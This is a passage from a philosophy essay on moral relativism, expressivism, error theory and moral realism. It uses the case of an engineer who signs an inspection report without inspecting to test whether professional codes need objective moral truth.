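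He then objects to relativism on moral grounds. Suppose Caligula's guards killed him. Whether they did right surely depends on what Caligula was like, what he would have done next and whether they had any other option, not on the opinion of a stranger two thousand years later.

An appraiser relativist can reply that the stranger judges the killing by her own standard, but that this standard may well be about cruelty and last resorts and need not mention her opinions. She can condemn or defend the guards for the same reasons as anyone else. Her relativism is a theory about what makes her judgment true, and it doesn't change her moral views.

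Agent relativism does change moral verdicts. It implies that a contract killer who has no scruples does nothing wrong, and that his victim's family are mistaken when they say he did. This is a substantial moral claim, and most people reject it. Dworkin and Sepielli therefore have a strong case that individual agent relativism, the version the no-wrongdoing argument needs, is itself a moral claim. If it is, its defenders cannot exempt it from what they say about moral claims in general. Nor can they answer the parity objection by saying that reason can settle disagreement about relativism but not moral disagreement, because disagreement about relativism is also moral. They can avoid contradiction by holding that relativism is the one moral truth that does not depend on anybody's standard.

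### Witches, simultaneity and noodles

Boghossian (2011), in the newspaper column *The Maze of Moral Relativism*, argues that this exception is fatal and that relativists who refuse to make it are no better off. He begins by asking what people should do when they stop believing in some kind of absolute fact. When people concluded that there were no witches, they stopped calling anyone a witch, except when describing what others had believed. When Einstein showed that no two events are simultaneous in an absolute sense, physicists instead became relativists about simultaneity, and they now say that events are simultaneous relative to a frame of reference.

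Boghossian argues that the cases differ because relative simultaneity is still a kind of simultaneity and plays much the same role in physics, whereas being a witch according to the beliefs of Salem is only a fact about what people there believed, not a way of being a witch.

Boghossian compares right and wrong to witches. When people decided that there were no witches, they stopped calling anyone a witch; they didn't become relativists about witches. He thinks relativism can't preserve moral judgments either. "Eating beef is wrong" tells people what not to do, but "Eating beef is wrong relative to the moral code of the Hindus" only describes the code, and someone who eats beef can agree with it. Boghossian concludes that if there are no absolute moral facts, we are left with nihilism, the view that nothing is right or wrong.

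If relativism collapses into nihilism, the critics have a better argument than their own. No act would then be wrong, whatever people's motives, and no act would be right either. This is as true of group relativism as of individual relativism.

Boghossian then considers etiquette, about which nearly everyone is a relativist. A guest at Buckingham Palace ought not to slurp his noodles, but a guest in Xian ought to, because hosts there take slurping as a sign of enjoyment. Both rules rest on a universal one, that we ought not to offend our hosts, other things being equal. A moral relativist could likewise say that everyone ought to follow their own code or their society's. But that is an absolute norm, and Boghossian sees no reason for relativists who accept one to stop there. The methods people ordinarily use to find moral truths suggest that local custom determines whether we may slurp, but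 not whether we may abuse children for fun.

Boghossian's point is stronger as a point about method than as one about the number of norms, since utilitarians also have a single basic principle and nobody thinks they must therefore accept a dozen. Someone who admits that there is an absolute moral truth has to argue for "follow your own code" against other candidate principles, and McFarland's example of the child abuser is a very good argument against it.

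The literary scholar Stanley Fish replied to the column by arguing that philosophical conclusions make no difference outside the seminar room, so a relativist would go on using moral words like anyone else. Boghossian agrees in his answer, *Does Philosophy Matter?*, that he cannot predict what relativists will do, but claims that they cannot consistently go on making moral judgments.

Relativists could also try to avoid nihilism by making truth relative without changing the meaning of "wrong", as Kölbel and MacFarlane do. Boghossian thinks the same problem recurs. Crispin Wright (2008), in *Fear of Relativism*, argues that this newer form of moral relativism is still vulnerable to objections, including some of Boghossian's.

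### How local rules could have force

Velleman accepts Boghossian's challenge. In the book that LibreTexts publishes online, he writes that a relativist who only denies that there is a universal morality is a nihilist. A relativist must also show that local moralities exist and really bind people. In his introduction, Velleman rules out two easy explanations of why local moralities bind people. Relativists cannot appeal to a universal duty to follow local customs, because they deny that there are universal duties. Nor can they appeal to the fear of punishment or the wish to fit in, because morality is supposed to bind people who care about neither.

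Velleman begins his own explanation with an example. He is walking down Fifth Avenue in New York, and a passer-by helps him by saying that Washington Square is straight ahead. Hearing that Washington Square lies straight ahead of David Velleman at noon on 1 January 2020 would help him only if he also knew that he was David Velleman and that it was noon on that day. Both sentences state the same fact, but only the first, which leaves out the person and the time, can guide him on its own.

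Velleman thinks that "wrong", as members of a community use it, carries an unstated "for us" in the same way. When an anthropologist names the community, the sentence becomes a neutral report. Boghossian's sentence about Hindus and beef is such a report, which is why it guides nobody. When one engineer tells another that signing unseen is wrong, though, the statement is meant to guide what the other does.

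The example of directions is a good answer to the comparison with witches. The way to Washington Square depends on where you start, and nobody concludes from this that there are no correct directions. But directions matter only to people who want to reach the place, and Velleman still has to explain why a community's rules matter to its members.

Velleman compares reasons to weights. A rock is heavy only where some force pulls it, and which way is down depends on where you are. The force that gives reasons their weight, he suggests, is the drive to live among other people and be understood by them. To deal with one another, people must quickly guess what others feel and intend, which they can do only if they mostly agree about what is serious, funny or offensive. Each community converges on its own ways of thinking, feeling and acting, and these give its members reasons. In a community that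 admires scholars, being a widely cited scholar is a reason to be admired. A member can say he just doesn't admire such a scholar, but Velleman thinks he then gives up any claim to justification.

Different communities can therefore have different reasons, and no reasons exist independently of every community. Some norms may appear in every community, such as the need to interpret others charitably. Velleman calls these ubiquitous rather than universal, because they hold separately within each community.

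Velleman applies this to female circumcision. The Kikuyu of Kenya may have reasons for the practice because they live as Kikuyu, and Westerners have reasons to abhor it because they live as Westerners. The Kikuyu may also have reasons of their own to abolish it, if it conflicts with other things they care about, and an outsider can point these out. But he thinks outsiders cannot assume such reasons exist.

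The weak point is the force Velleman chooses, because people can understand one another without approving of what they do. An engineer who takes a fee to sign off on work he hasn't inspected is easy to interpret, since greed is as ordinary as honesty. Velleman could reply that if the engineer's colleagues all take signatures seriously, he will seem strange to them if he does not. That gives him a reason to seem to care about inspections, but it is harder to find a reason for him to carry them out when nobody is watching. Velleman says his theory may only illustrate how the outline could be filled in. The outline still shows that Boghossian's step from relativism to nihilism is not automatic.

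### Tolerance

Many people like relativism because it seems to require tolerance. If other people's values are right for them and ours are right for us, it seems to follow that we should leave them alone. Boghossian remarks that such hopes attracted people to moral relativism in the first place.

Some relativists argue that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and that it is therefore wrong for people in one society to condemn another's values or interfere with them. In *Morality* (1972), Bernard Williams called this form of relativism possibly the most absurd view ever advanced in moral philosophy. He objected that the "wrong" in the conclusion is meant to apply to everyone, while the premise allows only wrongness relative to a given society.

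Williams used human sacrifice among the Ashanti of West Africa to show how people slide into the mistake. They start by saying that it was right for the Ashanti. They then take this to mean that it was right among the Ashanti, and then that human sacrifice among the Ashanti was right, so outsiders had no business interfering. The theory supports only the first claim. The most it can add is that not interfering was right for the outsiders' own society, and whether it was depends on that society.

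The American Anthropological Association's 1947 objection to a universal declaration of rights is open to the same criticism. If the people drafting the declaration came from a culture that valued universal rights, relativism alone gave them no reason to stop.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, a relativist can say that "people ought to be tolerant" is true relative to some standards. It will be false relative to others, and relativism does not guarantee that it is true relative to any. Realists can defend tolerance without this difficulty, for example with arguments from Locke or Mill. Believing that another society is wrong does not commit anyone to interfering with it.

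Adopting relativism can be self-defeating in the practical sense that Parfit described. Relativism sets no aims of its own, but a person may adopt it to promote tolerance. If he adopts agent relativism, he has to accept that a persecutor who acts on his own standard, or his society's, does no wrong, and so he gives up the judgment he most wanted to make. An appraiser relativist whose standard values tolerance can still condemn persecutors as firmly as any realist.

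In 1984 David Wong tried to give relativism a more modest part in the argument. He began with a principle from Kant, that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. Suppose that our society values freedom of speech and another restricts its press for the good of the community. If there were a single moral truth, we might be able to justify interfering by showing them what it is. If relativism is correct, we may be unable to give them a reason to accept our interference, and then the principle tells us to leave them alone. Relativism makes the principle apply more widely, but it does not support the principle itself. Kant rejected relativism, and a society that has never accepted his principle can interfere with its neighbours without doing wrong by its own standard.

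## Can someone who rejects objective moral truth still call an act wrong?

Boghossian thinks that people who stop believing in absolute moral facts should stop calling acts wrong, just as people stopped calling anyone a witch. Many philosophers who don't believe in such facts disagree. Contextualists and truth relativists develop different versions of appraiser relativism, while expressivists deny that moral judgments describe anything. On all three views, the engineer's colleague can say that he did wrong by signing without inspecting, even if his conscience is clear. The views differ over whether she contradicts him when he denies it.

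### Contextualism

Contextualists hold that "wrong" means something like "wrong by the relevant standard", and that the context in which someone speaks determines which standard is relevant. In the simplest version, that standard is the speaker's own, so "wrong" works rather like "I" or "here". Isidora Stojanovic's handbook chapter *Relativism* gives the example "I live here", which means that Inma lives in Paris if Inma says it in Paris, and that Tarek lives in Tbilisi if Tarek says it in Tbilisi.

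So when the colleague says that signing was wrong, she means that it breaks the standard she accepts, which is true. When the engineer answers that it was not wrong, he means that his own standard allows it, which is also true if he has understood that standard correctly.

Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, explains why contextualism attracts people. Moral judgments seem to have a built-in connection with motivation, since we expect someone who calls an act wrong to be against doing it. Contextualism accounts for this by holding that each person's "wrong" refers to the kind of act that person disapproves of.

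The problem with contextualism is that it seems to eliminate moral disagreement. If Dreier says "I do not live in Colorado" and Alastair says "I live in Colorado", they aren't disagreeing, because each is talking about himself. The argument between the engineer and his colleague seems to become the same kind of exchange. Moore and Lyons raised this problem for other theories.

Contextualists have a partial defence. Two people in different parts of a house can disagree about whether the keys are "here", because their conversation makes the whole house the relevant place. Similarly, if the engineer and his colleague both speak as engineers, "wrong" may mean "wrong by our profession's standard" to both. They then contradict each other, and he is mistaken. This defence doesn't cover the critic who lives next to the structure, who never accepted the profession's standard and may think it too lax.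 Dreier, who defended a version of contextualism in 1990, thinks part of the problem remains after all the defences.

Pérez-Navarro (2022) argues in *The Way Things Go* that contextualism implies that all moral standards are equally valid. He concludes that the colleague has to accept that she and the engineer both speak truly, so she can only suspend judgment about whether signing was wrong, full stop. This goes too far, because Dreier can accept that Alastair speaks truly when he says he lives in Colorado without becoming unsure where he himself lives. In the same way, the colleague can grant that the engineer's sentence is true when he says it and still say that he did wrong, in her own sense of the word. But she can't say that he is mistaken to deny it, which is what a disciplinary board usually wants to say.

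### Truth relativism

Truth relativists such as Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane try to preserve the idea that the colleague and the engineer disagree. In their view, both are judging the same claim, that signing was wrong. The claim doesn't mention anyone's standard, but its truth depends on the standard someone brings to it.

The same claim may be true at one time and false at another. Dreier imagines Dolley Madison, whose husband became president in 1809, saying that the United States has never had a black president. What she said was true then and is false now. On one account of tense, the claim itself has not changed, and we are assessing it at a different time. Truth relativists treat moral standards as this account treats times, so the same moral claim can be true by one standard and false by another.

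In MacFarlane's version, whether a claim is true depends on what he calls the context of assessment, the situation of the person judging it. He developed this view for claims about matters such as taste, and other philosophers have extended it to morality. Applied to the inspection report, it implies that the engineer's statement "I did nothing wrong" is true when he assesses it and false when his colleague does, and that no neutral position exists from which it is simply true or false.

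This answers the charge that relativists contradict themselves by calling both judgments true. Nobody has to call both true, because each person assesses them by a single standard, and no consistent standard both forbids and permits the same signature. The premise that the two views are equally valid also fails. Pérez-Navarro argues that the colleague can imagine how things look by the engineer's standard, and may revise her own after comparing the two. But when she decides whether signing was wrong, she can use only the standard she actually holds. By that standard his view is false, so she has no reason to call it as valid as hers.

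Truth relativists don't have to accept that every moral claim is true by some standard. Stojanovic points out that relativism requires only that the truth of some claims varies from one standard to another. There may be limits on what counts as a moral standard. One limit might exclude any standard that both requires and forbids the same act, and another any that approves of genocide. She thinks the most pressing question for relativists may be whether such limits are themselves absolute.

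Critics doubt that truth relativists have restored disagreement. As MacFarlane himself shows, one person can accept a claim that another rejects without the two disagreeing. Suppose someone says at two o'clock that Joe is sitting, and someone else denies it at three. If claims like this leave out the time, one person has accepted what the other has rejected, but they don't disagree, since Joe may have stood up.

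Kölbel answers that nobody ought to believe a claim that is false from their own perspective. The colleague therefore cannot adopt the engineer's view without changing her mind. Ragnar Francén replies that this still isn't disagreement. Immanuel Kant and the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart could agree that punishing an innocent man is wrong from Kant's perspective and not wrong from Smart's, which might leave them nothing to dispute.

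MacFarlane looks for the answer in how people use moral claims. Anyone may challenge a claim that is false by their own standard, and the speaker can meet the challenge by showing that the claim is true by the speaker's standard. Dreier responds with an invented game that has the same rules. A player with a headache announces, "It is throbby in here," and another player, who feels fine, objects. The first shows that his claim is true by his own standard by clutching his head and reaching for the ibuprofen. Both players have followed the rules, but they have nothing to disagree about.

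MacFarlane suggests that a practice of challenging each other has a point when people need to bring their attitudes into line. Engineers need this because people who cross a bridge rely on an inspector's signature to mean the same thing whoever the inspector is. People have no such need to make their headaches match. Engineers therefore have a reason to argue about signatures, but Dreier thinks this explanation gets the order wrong. The colleague will feel challenged by the engineer's attitude only if she already sees it as conflicting with hers, and the theory was supposed to explain that conflict.

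### Expressivism

Expressivists hold that when the colleague calls the signature wrong, she expresses her opposition to it rather than reporting that she is opposed. Moore's speaker who says that it is raining shows what he thinks, but he is talking about the weather. Likewise, the colleague shows her opposition, but she is talking about signing, so her opposition makes her statement sincere without making it true.

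The two engineers can then disagree as two friends do when one suggests an evening at the cinema and the other insists on a concert. Neither friend has described anything, but they can't both get their way. The example comes from Charles Stevenson, an early expressivist.

A. J. Ayer, another early expressivist, concluded in 1936 that moral sentences are neither true nor false. In *Quasi-realism in moral philosophy*, Simon Blackburn (2002) describes moralising as a practical activity in which we express attitudes and put pressure on people's plans and conduct. Unlike Ayer, he thinks we can still speak of moral truth, and he calls the attempt to justify this "quasi-realism". The first step is that calling a judgment true adds nothing to making it, so "It is true that signing was wrong" expresses the same opposition as "Signing was wrong".

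Bex-Priestley (2018) explains in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* that, on this strategy, "Torture is wrong regardless of what we think of it" can express disapproval of torture in all circumstances, including those in which people like it. An expressivist can therefore say, as a moral realist would, that the engineer would have been wrong even if every engineer had approved, because the expressivist's disapproval of signing unseen extends to professions that approve of it.

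Expressivists also treat the critics' premises as expressions of moral attitudes. Someone who says that the engineer's view of his signature is as valid as his colleague's may be refusing to side with either of them. The colleague has taken a side, so she rejects that attitude. The claim that an act is wrong only if the agent's own standard forbids it also expresses an attitude, that of opposing people only when they act against their consciences. Someone could adopt this attitude, but expressivism gives them no reason to, and McFarland's child abuser is a good reason not to.

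Some expressivists keep more of the ordinary picture of moral judgment than others do. Horgan and Timmons (2000), in *Nondescriptivist Cognitivism*, hold that moral judgments are genuine beliefs but, unlike other beliefs, don't describe facts.

Expressivists hold that calling an act wrong expresses opposition to it, so they have trouble explaining sentences that use "wrong" without expressing opposition. For example, a person can say "If signing was wrong, the engineer should withdraw the report" without being against signing. Allan Gibbard's solution starts from the idea that moral and similar judgments express plans. He represents these judgments by sets of complete plans, each covering every situation a person could be in, much as philosophers represent beliefs by sets of possible worlds. He then uses logical relations between the sets to explain the "if".

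Dreier thinks the solution has a gap. A person can think an act required, forbidden or optional, but can only plan to do it or plan not to do it. Being undecided is not the same as thinking the act optional, because someone who thinks it optional has made up her mind. To fill the gap, an expressivist needs to explain what it is for two states of mind to disagree.

A clash between plans doesn't explain moral disagreement. Dreier imagines two people with headaches and one dose of painkiller. One thinks that people ought to put up with pain, and the other thinks that people ought to take medicine. Their plans are compatible, but they still disagree. Dreier tentatively suggests that moral judgments are like preferences, which can be incoherent. On this view, the colleague disagrees with the engineer because she couldn't add his attitude to her own without changing her mind about something. Dreier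 doesn't regard this as a full theory, and he notes that contextualists could adopt it too. If he is right, expressivists have no advantage over contextualists in explaining disagreement.

### Is expressivism relativism after all?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philippa Foot, Paul Bloomfield, Russ Shafer-Landau and others think that views like expressivism are committed to some form of relativism. A. W. Moore gives a reason to think so in *Quasi-realism and Relativism*, a review of a book by Blackburn. If an ethic reflects people's attitudes, people with different attitudes will have different ethics, "each with an equal claim to truth". He adds that this might mean only that a rival to the human ethic is possible in the abstract.

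Blackburn rejects the charge, as do Horgan and Timmons (2006) in *Expressivism, yes! Relativism, no!*. They ask what someone means when she says that the two engineers' views are equally true. If she means only that people have different attitudes, she is stating a fact that realists also accept. If she means that both views are true, she is endorsing both, which anyone who is against signing unseen will refuse to do. So expressivists can accept that there are many moral opinions without concluding that there are many moral truths.

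In *The Subjectivist Consequences of Expressivism*, Suikkanen examines a related worry, that expressivism makes right and wrong depend on the speaker's feelings, like the theory that Moore attacked. The expressivist colleague can reject this. She can say that signing unseen would not become right if she came to approve of it, because she now opposes it even in that case.

These replies show that an expressivist needn't accept the equal-validity premise. But if an engineer asks why her attitude should count for more than his, they add nothing to the moral reasons she already has, such as that people will rely on the report. If he doesn't care about those reasons, no fact independent of everyone's attitudes will settle the matter. Some critics mean only this when they call expressivism relativist, and expressivists accept it. In *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, Streumer (2025) argues that reductive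 realists, who often face the charge of relativism too, can make the same replies.

### Could the colleague be fundamentally mistaken?

If moral judgments don't describe facts, it is hard to see what the colleague is worried about when she thinks she might be wrong. Blackburn answers that she is worried she would change her mind if she improved, for instance by becoming better informed, more sensitive or more coherent. He said it would be "unpardonably smug" of anyone to think herself exempt from such defects.

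Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and Fundamental Moral Error*, argued that this account breaks down for the deepest errors. He calls a belief stable if no change that the believer would regard as an improvement would lead her to give it up. A person is fundamentally mistaken if she has a stable moral belief that is false. Applied to the colleague's belief that signing unseen is wrong, his argument is this:

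1. If her belief is stable, no improvement would lead her to give it up.
2. On Blackburn's account, her belief is mistaken only if some improvement would lead her to give it up.
3. Therefore her belief cannot be both stable and mistaken.

She knows this without examining the belief. But she can't say the same about the engineer, because she may think the changes he would call improvements are worthless. So she has to think that other people can be fundamentally wrong about morality but that she can't.

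Blackburn, in *Truth and a Priori Possibility* (2009), replied that Egan had confused changes that are improvements with changes that the believer would regard as improvements. The colleague's belief might survive every change she would regard as an improvement, but not every change that is one. Ridge, in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015), accepts the distinction but thinks Blackburn still has to explain what state of mind a person is in when she thinks, "My belief is stable, but it might be mistaken." Sebastian Köhler argued that no coherent state of mind fits this thought on Blackburn's account. The changes the colleague regards as improvements are simply the ones she approves of, so she can't separate the two kinds of change in her own case.

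Ridge's solution depends on the difference between "would" and "could". The colleague can believe that her view would survive every improvement while admitting that it could fail to, just as people often believe that something will happen while admitting that it might not. She would have to rule out error only if she were certain that her view was stable, and Ridge thinks that anyone so certain would be smug, whatever her theory of ethics.

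Bex-Priestley finds that this doesn't quite remove the problem. Unlike a realist, even a modest expressivist has to accept that if one of her moral beliefs is in fact stable, it is true. He concludes that quasi-realists can't say everything realists say. But he thinks the loss is small, because an expressivist can still doubt any of her moral beliefs. The one thing she can't think is that she has a false belief that nothing she would count as an improvement could correct.

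He even counts this as an advantage. A realist has to explain why she has access to the moral truth and the coherent Caligula does not, whereas an expressivist can't coherently suppose that she lacks access to it. This is little comfort because, as Ridge remarks, everyone who accepts the theory can claim the same guarantee, and a Caligula could accept it too. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014), by James Lenman, instead tries to weaken Egan's objection by examining what is wrong with being smug.

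Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't support the critics' claim that nobody ever does wrong. The immunity covers only a person's own stable beliefs, so the colleague can still condemn the engineer, and a disciplinary board can still discover that it misjudged a case.

### Error theory

Error theorists agree with realists that moral judgments are claims about moral facts, but they think no such facts exist, so the judgments are false. J. L. Mackie defended this view in 1977, and Richard Joyce has developed it since. They hold that calling an act wrong means saying that people have a reason not to do it whatever they want, and that no such reasons exist. An error theorist therefore accepts, without needing either of the critics' premises, that no act is wrong, even one that a person does against their own conscience. She can still support a professional code as a useful convention. Engineers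 can agree to inspect before they sign, as drivers agree to keep to one side of the road, and they can expel members who break the agreement. But on this view, whether an engineer has any reason to keep the rule depends on what he wants, and one who cares only about his fee and is sure nobody will find out may have none.

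## Would moral realism give a professional code what relativism denies it?

Unlike an error theorist, a moral realist thinks that an engineer who cares only about his fee does wrong by signing for an inspection that never happened. Realists also reject the equal-validity premise, because if there is a truth about whether signing is wrong, he and his colleague cannot both be right about it, however sincere the engineer is.

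A realist can accept the motivation premise, as Socrates more or less did, because even if everyone acted only on what they found justified, some of them would still be mistaken. So when a disciplinary board tells the engineer that he did wrong, as well as that he broke a rule, it may be right, and he can't defend himself by pointing to his own standard.

Expressivists and appraiser relativists can also condemn the engineer, so none of this is a reason to believe moral realism. Anyone who thinks a code needs realism has to argue for it on other grounds.

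### Enoch on standing one's ground

The philosopher David Enoch defends a strong form of realism in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), holding that there are objective moral truths and that they are not natural facts. In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics*, he compares two kinds of disagreement. People arguing about whether bitter chocolate is better than milk chocolate feel that they are stating their preferences, while people arguing about whether human actions affect global warming feel that they are trying to get at the truth.

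Enoch's 2011 argument concerns how people ought to behave in such disagreements. Two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one wants to play tennis and the other wants to see a film. They should toss a coin or take turns. If one of them insisted on tennis, he would be treating his wish as more important just because it was his. Enoch holds that conflicts of mere preference call for impartial solutions like these, and writes, "Standing one's ground is, in such cases, morally wrong."

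Disagreements about facts are different. Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, give the example of two people defusing a bomb. One correctly thinks they should cut the red wire, and the other thinks they should cut the blue one, which would kill them both. The first person shouldn't agree to toss a coin.

Enoch thinks that moral disagreements are like the one about the wires. Suppose two researchers are planning an experiment on animals and can choose between a painless method and a slightly cheaper one that causes serious suffering. One thinks that the suffering matters morally, and the other thinks it doesn't. The argument then runs:

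1. In a conflict of mere preferences, each side should accept an impartial solution.
2. If moral judgments only reflect people's preferences, moral disagreements are conflicts of mere preferences.
3. The researcher who wants to spare the animals may refuse to toss a coin.
4. Therefore moral judgments do not only reflect people's preferences.

The same seems true of engineers. If two of them had to submit a joint report and only one wanted to inspect the structure first, she could reasonably refuse to settle the disagreement by tossing a coin.

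Enoch admits that the first premise has many exceptions, and that people should sometimes compromise about facts too, especially when they have no better evidence than their opponents. But he thinks that in many cases a clash of preferences calls for compromise and a moral clash does not.

Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, think that he has picked out the wrong difference. People often don't have to compromise over preferences. If you want to eat Brussels sprouts and I want you to eat dog food, you needn't compromise by mixing the two. People also ought to compromise over some moral questions. Suppose two friends plan to volunteer together, and one thinks it morally better to help an amateur film society, while the other prefers to teach tennis to troubled young people. Neither should insist. Manne and Sobel suggest that people may stand their ground when it is important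 that they get their way, whether they disagree about morality or preferences.

Manne and Sobel test this on a married couple who share their evening meals. Jack wants to start eating shrimp, and Jill doesn't, in one version because she finds shrimp disgusting and in the other because she thinks eating them is wrong. Manne and Sobel think she may refuse in both versions, because it is fairly important for people to be able to veto what they eat. If they are right, the engineer who insists on inspecting may do so because lives depend on it, and a person doesn't have to be a realist to say that.

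Sepielli, in a review of *Taking Morality Seriously*, defends the coin toss but asks who is taking part. Suppose one person wants to look after a stray dog and another wants to torture it. The dog has a very strong interest in the outcome, so an impartial solution favours the dog. Björnsson and Francén Olinder similarly argue that to think an act is right is to think it takes proper account of everyone it affects, so a person who insists on it isn't favouring herself.

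These replies seem to me enough to save expressivism, because an expressivist can oppose a coin toss out of concern for the dog. But they don't save the equal-validity premise. Anyone who thought the two engineers' views equally valid would have to explain why the engineers shouldn't toss a coin. The importance of the inspection couldn't be the reason, because the view that it is unimportant would be just as valid.

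Enoch needs a further argument to get from here to his own kind of realism. When we deliberate, he says, we take ourselves to be looking for the right answer, not inventing one. We can't give up deliberating, so he thinks we are entitled to believe in the truths deliberation presupposes, just as scientists are entitled to believe in the electrons their explanations require. Sepielli doubts that we are committed to everything that seems true while we deliberate. A stick in water looks bent, but a person who knows about the illusion isn't committed to thinking the stick is bent.

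### The comparison with mathematics

People often doubt that morality is objective because moral beliefs have natural causes and people disagree about them. Franklin (2021) replies in *'Let no-one ignorant of geometry…'* that we don't doubt the objectivity of mathematics for these reasons. Human beings evolved the ability to count, and children learn arithmetic from adults, but two and two would make four even if nobody had evolved or learned to add.

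His example of a mathematical truth that governs ordinary life comes from Königsberg, where seven bridges connected two islands and two river banks. The citizens noticed that they couldn't cross every bridge exactly once in a single walk. The mathematician Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century that nobody could. Each time a walker passes through a piece of land, he uses one bridge to arrive and another to leave. Only the places where the walk starts and ends can therefore have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four pieces of land did. Nobody decided this, and a citizen who disagreed would have been wrong.

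Franklin thinks that ethics also contains truths of this kind, above all about the equal worth of persons. He compares them with the principle of symmetry, that equal weights at equal distances balance, from which Archimedes derived the law of the lever. If people have equal worth, their skin colour or wealth should not affect how we treat them unless someone can show that it is relevant. When Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas debated slavery in 1858, Douglas said that the men who declared all men equal had been thinking only of white men. Franklin thinks Douglas was probably right about what those men were thinking, but that Lincoln was right about what the principle implied.

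Morality differs from mathematics in that people can easily treat others unjustly, but they can't walk the bridges in the way that Euler ruled out. Franklin answers that moral truths limit what we can do *rightly*, and that people can ignore mathematics too, like a dishonest accountant who adds one dollar to another and records three.

The comparison works less well against the doubt about natural causes, because it matters why evolution favoured the beliefs. An ancestor who saw two lions enter a cave and one come out did better if he subtracted correctly, because one lion was still inside. But an ancestor who felt a duty to her children would have left more descendants whether or not she had such a duty. Björnsson and Francén Olinder press this point against Enoch. On Enoch's view, moral facts play no part in explaining why we find a moral judgment plausible, so they argue that its plausibility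 is no sign that it is true. Enoch answers that survival is good, and that evolution favoured creatures who believed so. Björnsson and Francén Olinder reply that this kind of explanation is too easy to construct, since it assumes some of the moral truths in question.

Against evolutionary explanations of morality, Franklin argues that the models that explain altruism also explain nepotism and tribal warfare, and that genocide can spread a man's genes very effectively. If morality were only a set of evolved strategies, he says, we would have no basis for calling altruism good and genocide bad. This is a good reason not to treat an evolutionary explanation as a guide to conduct. It doesn't show that the distinction has an objective basis, since an expressivist would draw it without one, by opposing genocide.

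On disagreement, critics can use the comparison with mathematics against the realist. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane accepts that ethics resembles mathematics but is a pluralist about both. Euclid's parallel postulate implies that, given a line and a point not on it, exactly one line through the point never meets the first. This is true in Euclid's geometry and false in others, and there is no further question of which geometry is correct. Clarke-Doane thinks most mathematical claims are like this. Franklin replies that the postulate is incomplete until someone specifies which geometry it is about, and is then simply true or false. He concedes that mathematicians may never settle some questions about very large infinite sets, but he compares ethics with arithmetic, where they have no such trouble.

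The comparison with arithmetic may be too generous to ethics. Nearly everyone who understands arithmetic accepts it, but Franklin himself says that Plato and Aristotle had no principle of the equality of persons, and that the contemporary philosopher Peter Singer rejects that principle in favour of the equality of interests, including those of animals. The comparison shows that natural origins and disagreement don't by themselves rule out objectivity, but it gives us little reason to think that ethics is as secure as arithmetic.

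### Ross's list of duties

In place of relativism, McFarland offers engineers the duties that W. D. Ross listed in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross thought we have duties to keep our promises (fidelity), to make up for harm we have done (reparation), to repay kindness (gratitude), to distribute benefits as people deserve (justice), to do good to others (beneficence), to improve ourselves, and to avoid harming others.

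Ross, a realist, made the comparison with mathematics before Franklin did. He wrote that the rightness of keeping a promise is "self-evident just like a mathematical axiom". But he said that such an act is right *prima facie*, meaning that the promise counts in its favour but something else may count more heavily against it. For example, a doctor should break a lunch appointment to treat an injured stranger.

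McFarland bases the duties on experience common to all human beings, who avoid pain, seek happiness, form families and live in societies. He also observes that people who violate these duties usually make excuses. They say they had no choice, didn't know what they were doing, or had a more important duty. They wouldn't need excuses if they didn't recognise the duties.

The list explains much of what is wrong with the engineer's signature. People rely on his report as they would on a promise, and he exposes them to harm. It also suggests why engineers, nurses and lawyers have similar rules about honesty. For a realist, these rules apply general duties to particular jobs and would be binding even if nobody had written them down.

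Relativists could accept most of this. David Wong, who thinks that human nature limits what can count as a true morality, would expect any society to have rules about promises and harm. If McFarland's evidence for the list is that wise people of good will in many cultures accept it, he needs a way to identify those people without assuming the list. The greater difficulty for a professional code is that the duties conflict, and the list doesn't rank them. McFarland says only that people must examine where and how the principles apply. Engineers hardly need help to see that false reports are wrong, but they do need it when honesty to the public means breaking a promise to a client. In that case, the list only names the duties on each side.

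### Disagreement that survives reflection

The most common objection to moral realism is that people disagree about morality. Disagreement alone proves little, since one side may be wrong, as the ancient Greeks could have been about slavery. The serious version concerns what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021, revised by Folke Tersman in March 2026) calls radical disagreement, which would persist even if both sides knew all the facts, reasoned well and had no biases. We would expect such people to find any moral truth that could be found. If they would still disagree, then either there is no moral truth or they cannot find it, and a truth that nobody could find would be of little use in writing a professional code.

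Realists have several arguments that radical disagreement is rare. One is that many moral disputes depend on disputes about facts. For example, people who disagree about the death penalty often disagree about whether it prevents murders. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, accepts this but thinks it can't explain all moral disagreement. He finds it very unlikely that a Nazi would join the human rights community after learning the physiology of pain.

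Enoch gives more weight to self-interest. Peter Singer and Peter Unger think we should give nearly everything we own to famine relief. If they are right, almost everyone else has a strong motive not to see it, because they would have to give up their belongings or admit that they are behaving terribly. Enoch points out that the American South, not the North, defended slavery, and that it would be very surprising to find the rich believing in socialism and the poor in libertarianism. Mathematicians seldom have so much at stake, which would help explain why they disagree less.

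Some moral disagreements may conceal agreement, as when two societies treat their old people very differently because they apply the same principle in different circumstances. C. D. Meyers has argued that people in moral disputes often share the same values, though *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Notre Dame, argues that this defence of realism fails. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, defends realism by doubting that very different communities disagree at all. If the Aztecs used their word for "permissible" so differently from us that it expressed another concept, then their approval of human sacrifice doesn't contradict our condemnation of it. Even if this is right about the Aztecs, it can't explain away a disagreement between two doctors who trained at the same hospital and presumably share the same moral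 concepts.

There may still be empirical evidence of radical disagreement. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett found that white people in the American South were more accepting of violence in response to insults than those in the North, and traced this to the herding societies from which many Southern settlers came. John Doris and other philosophers argue that better information wouldn't remove the difference. Realists can answer that we don't know whether the two groups would still disagree if they thought hard about their views. But moral philosophers do think hard about theirs, and they remain divided between utilitarians, Kantians and others. Derek Parfit replied that secular moral philosophy is fairly young, so people may yet come to agree.

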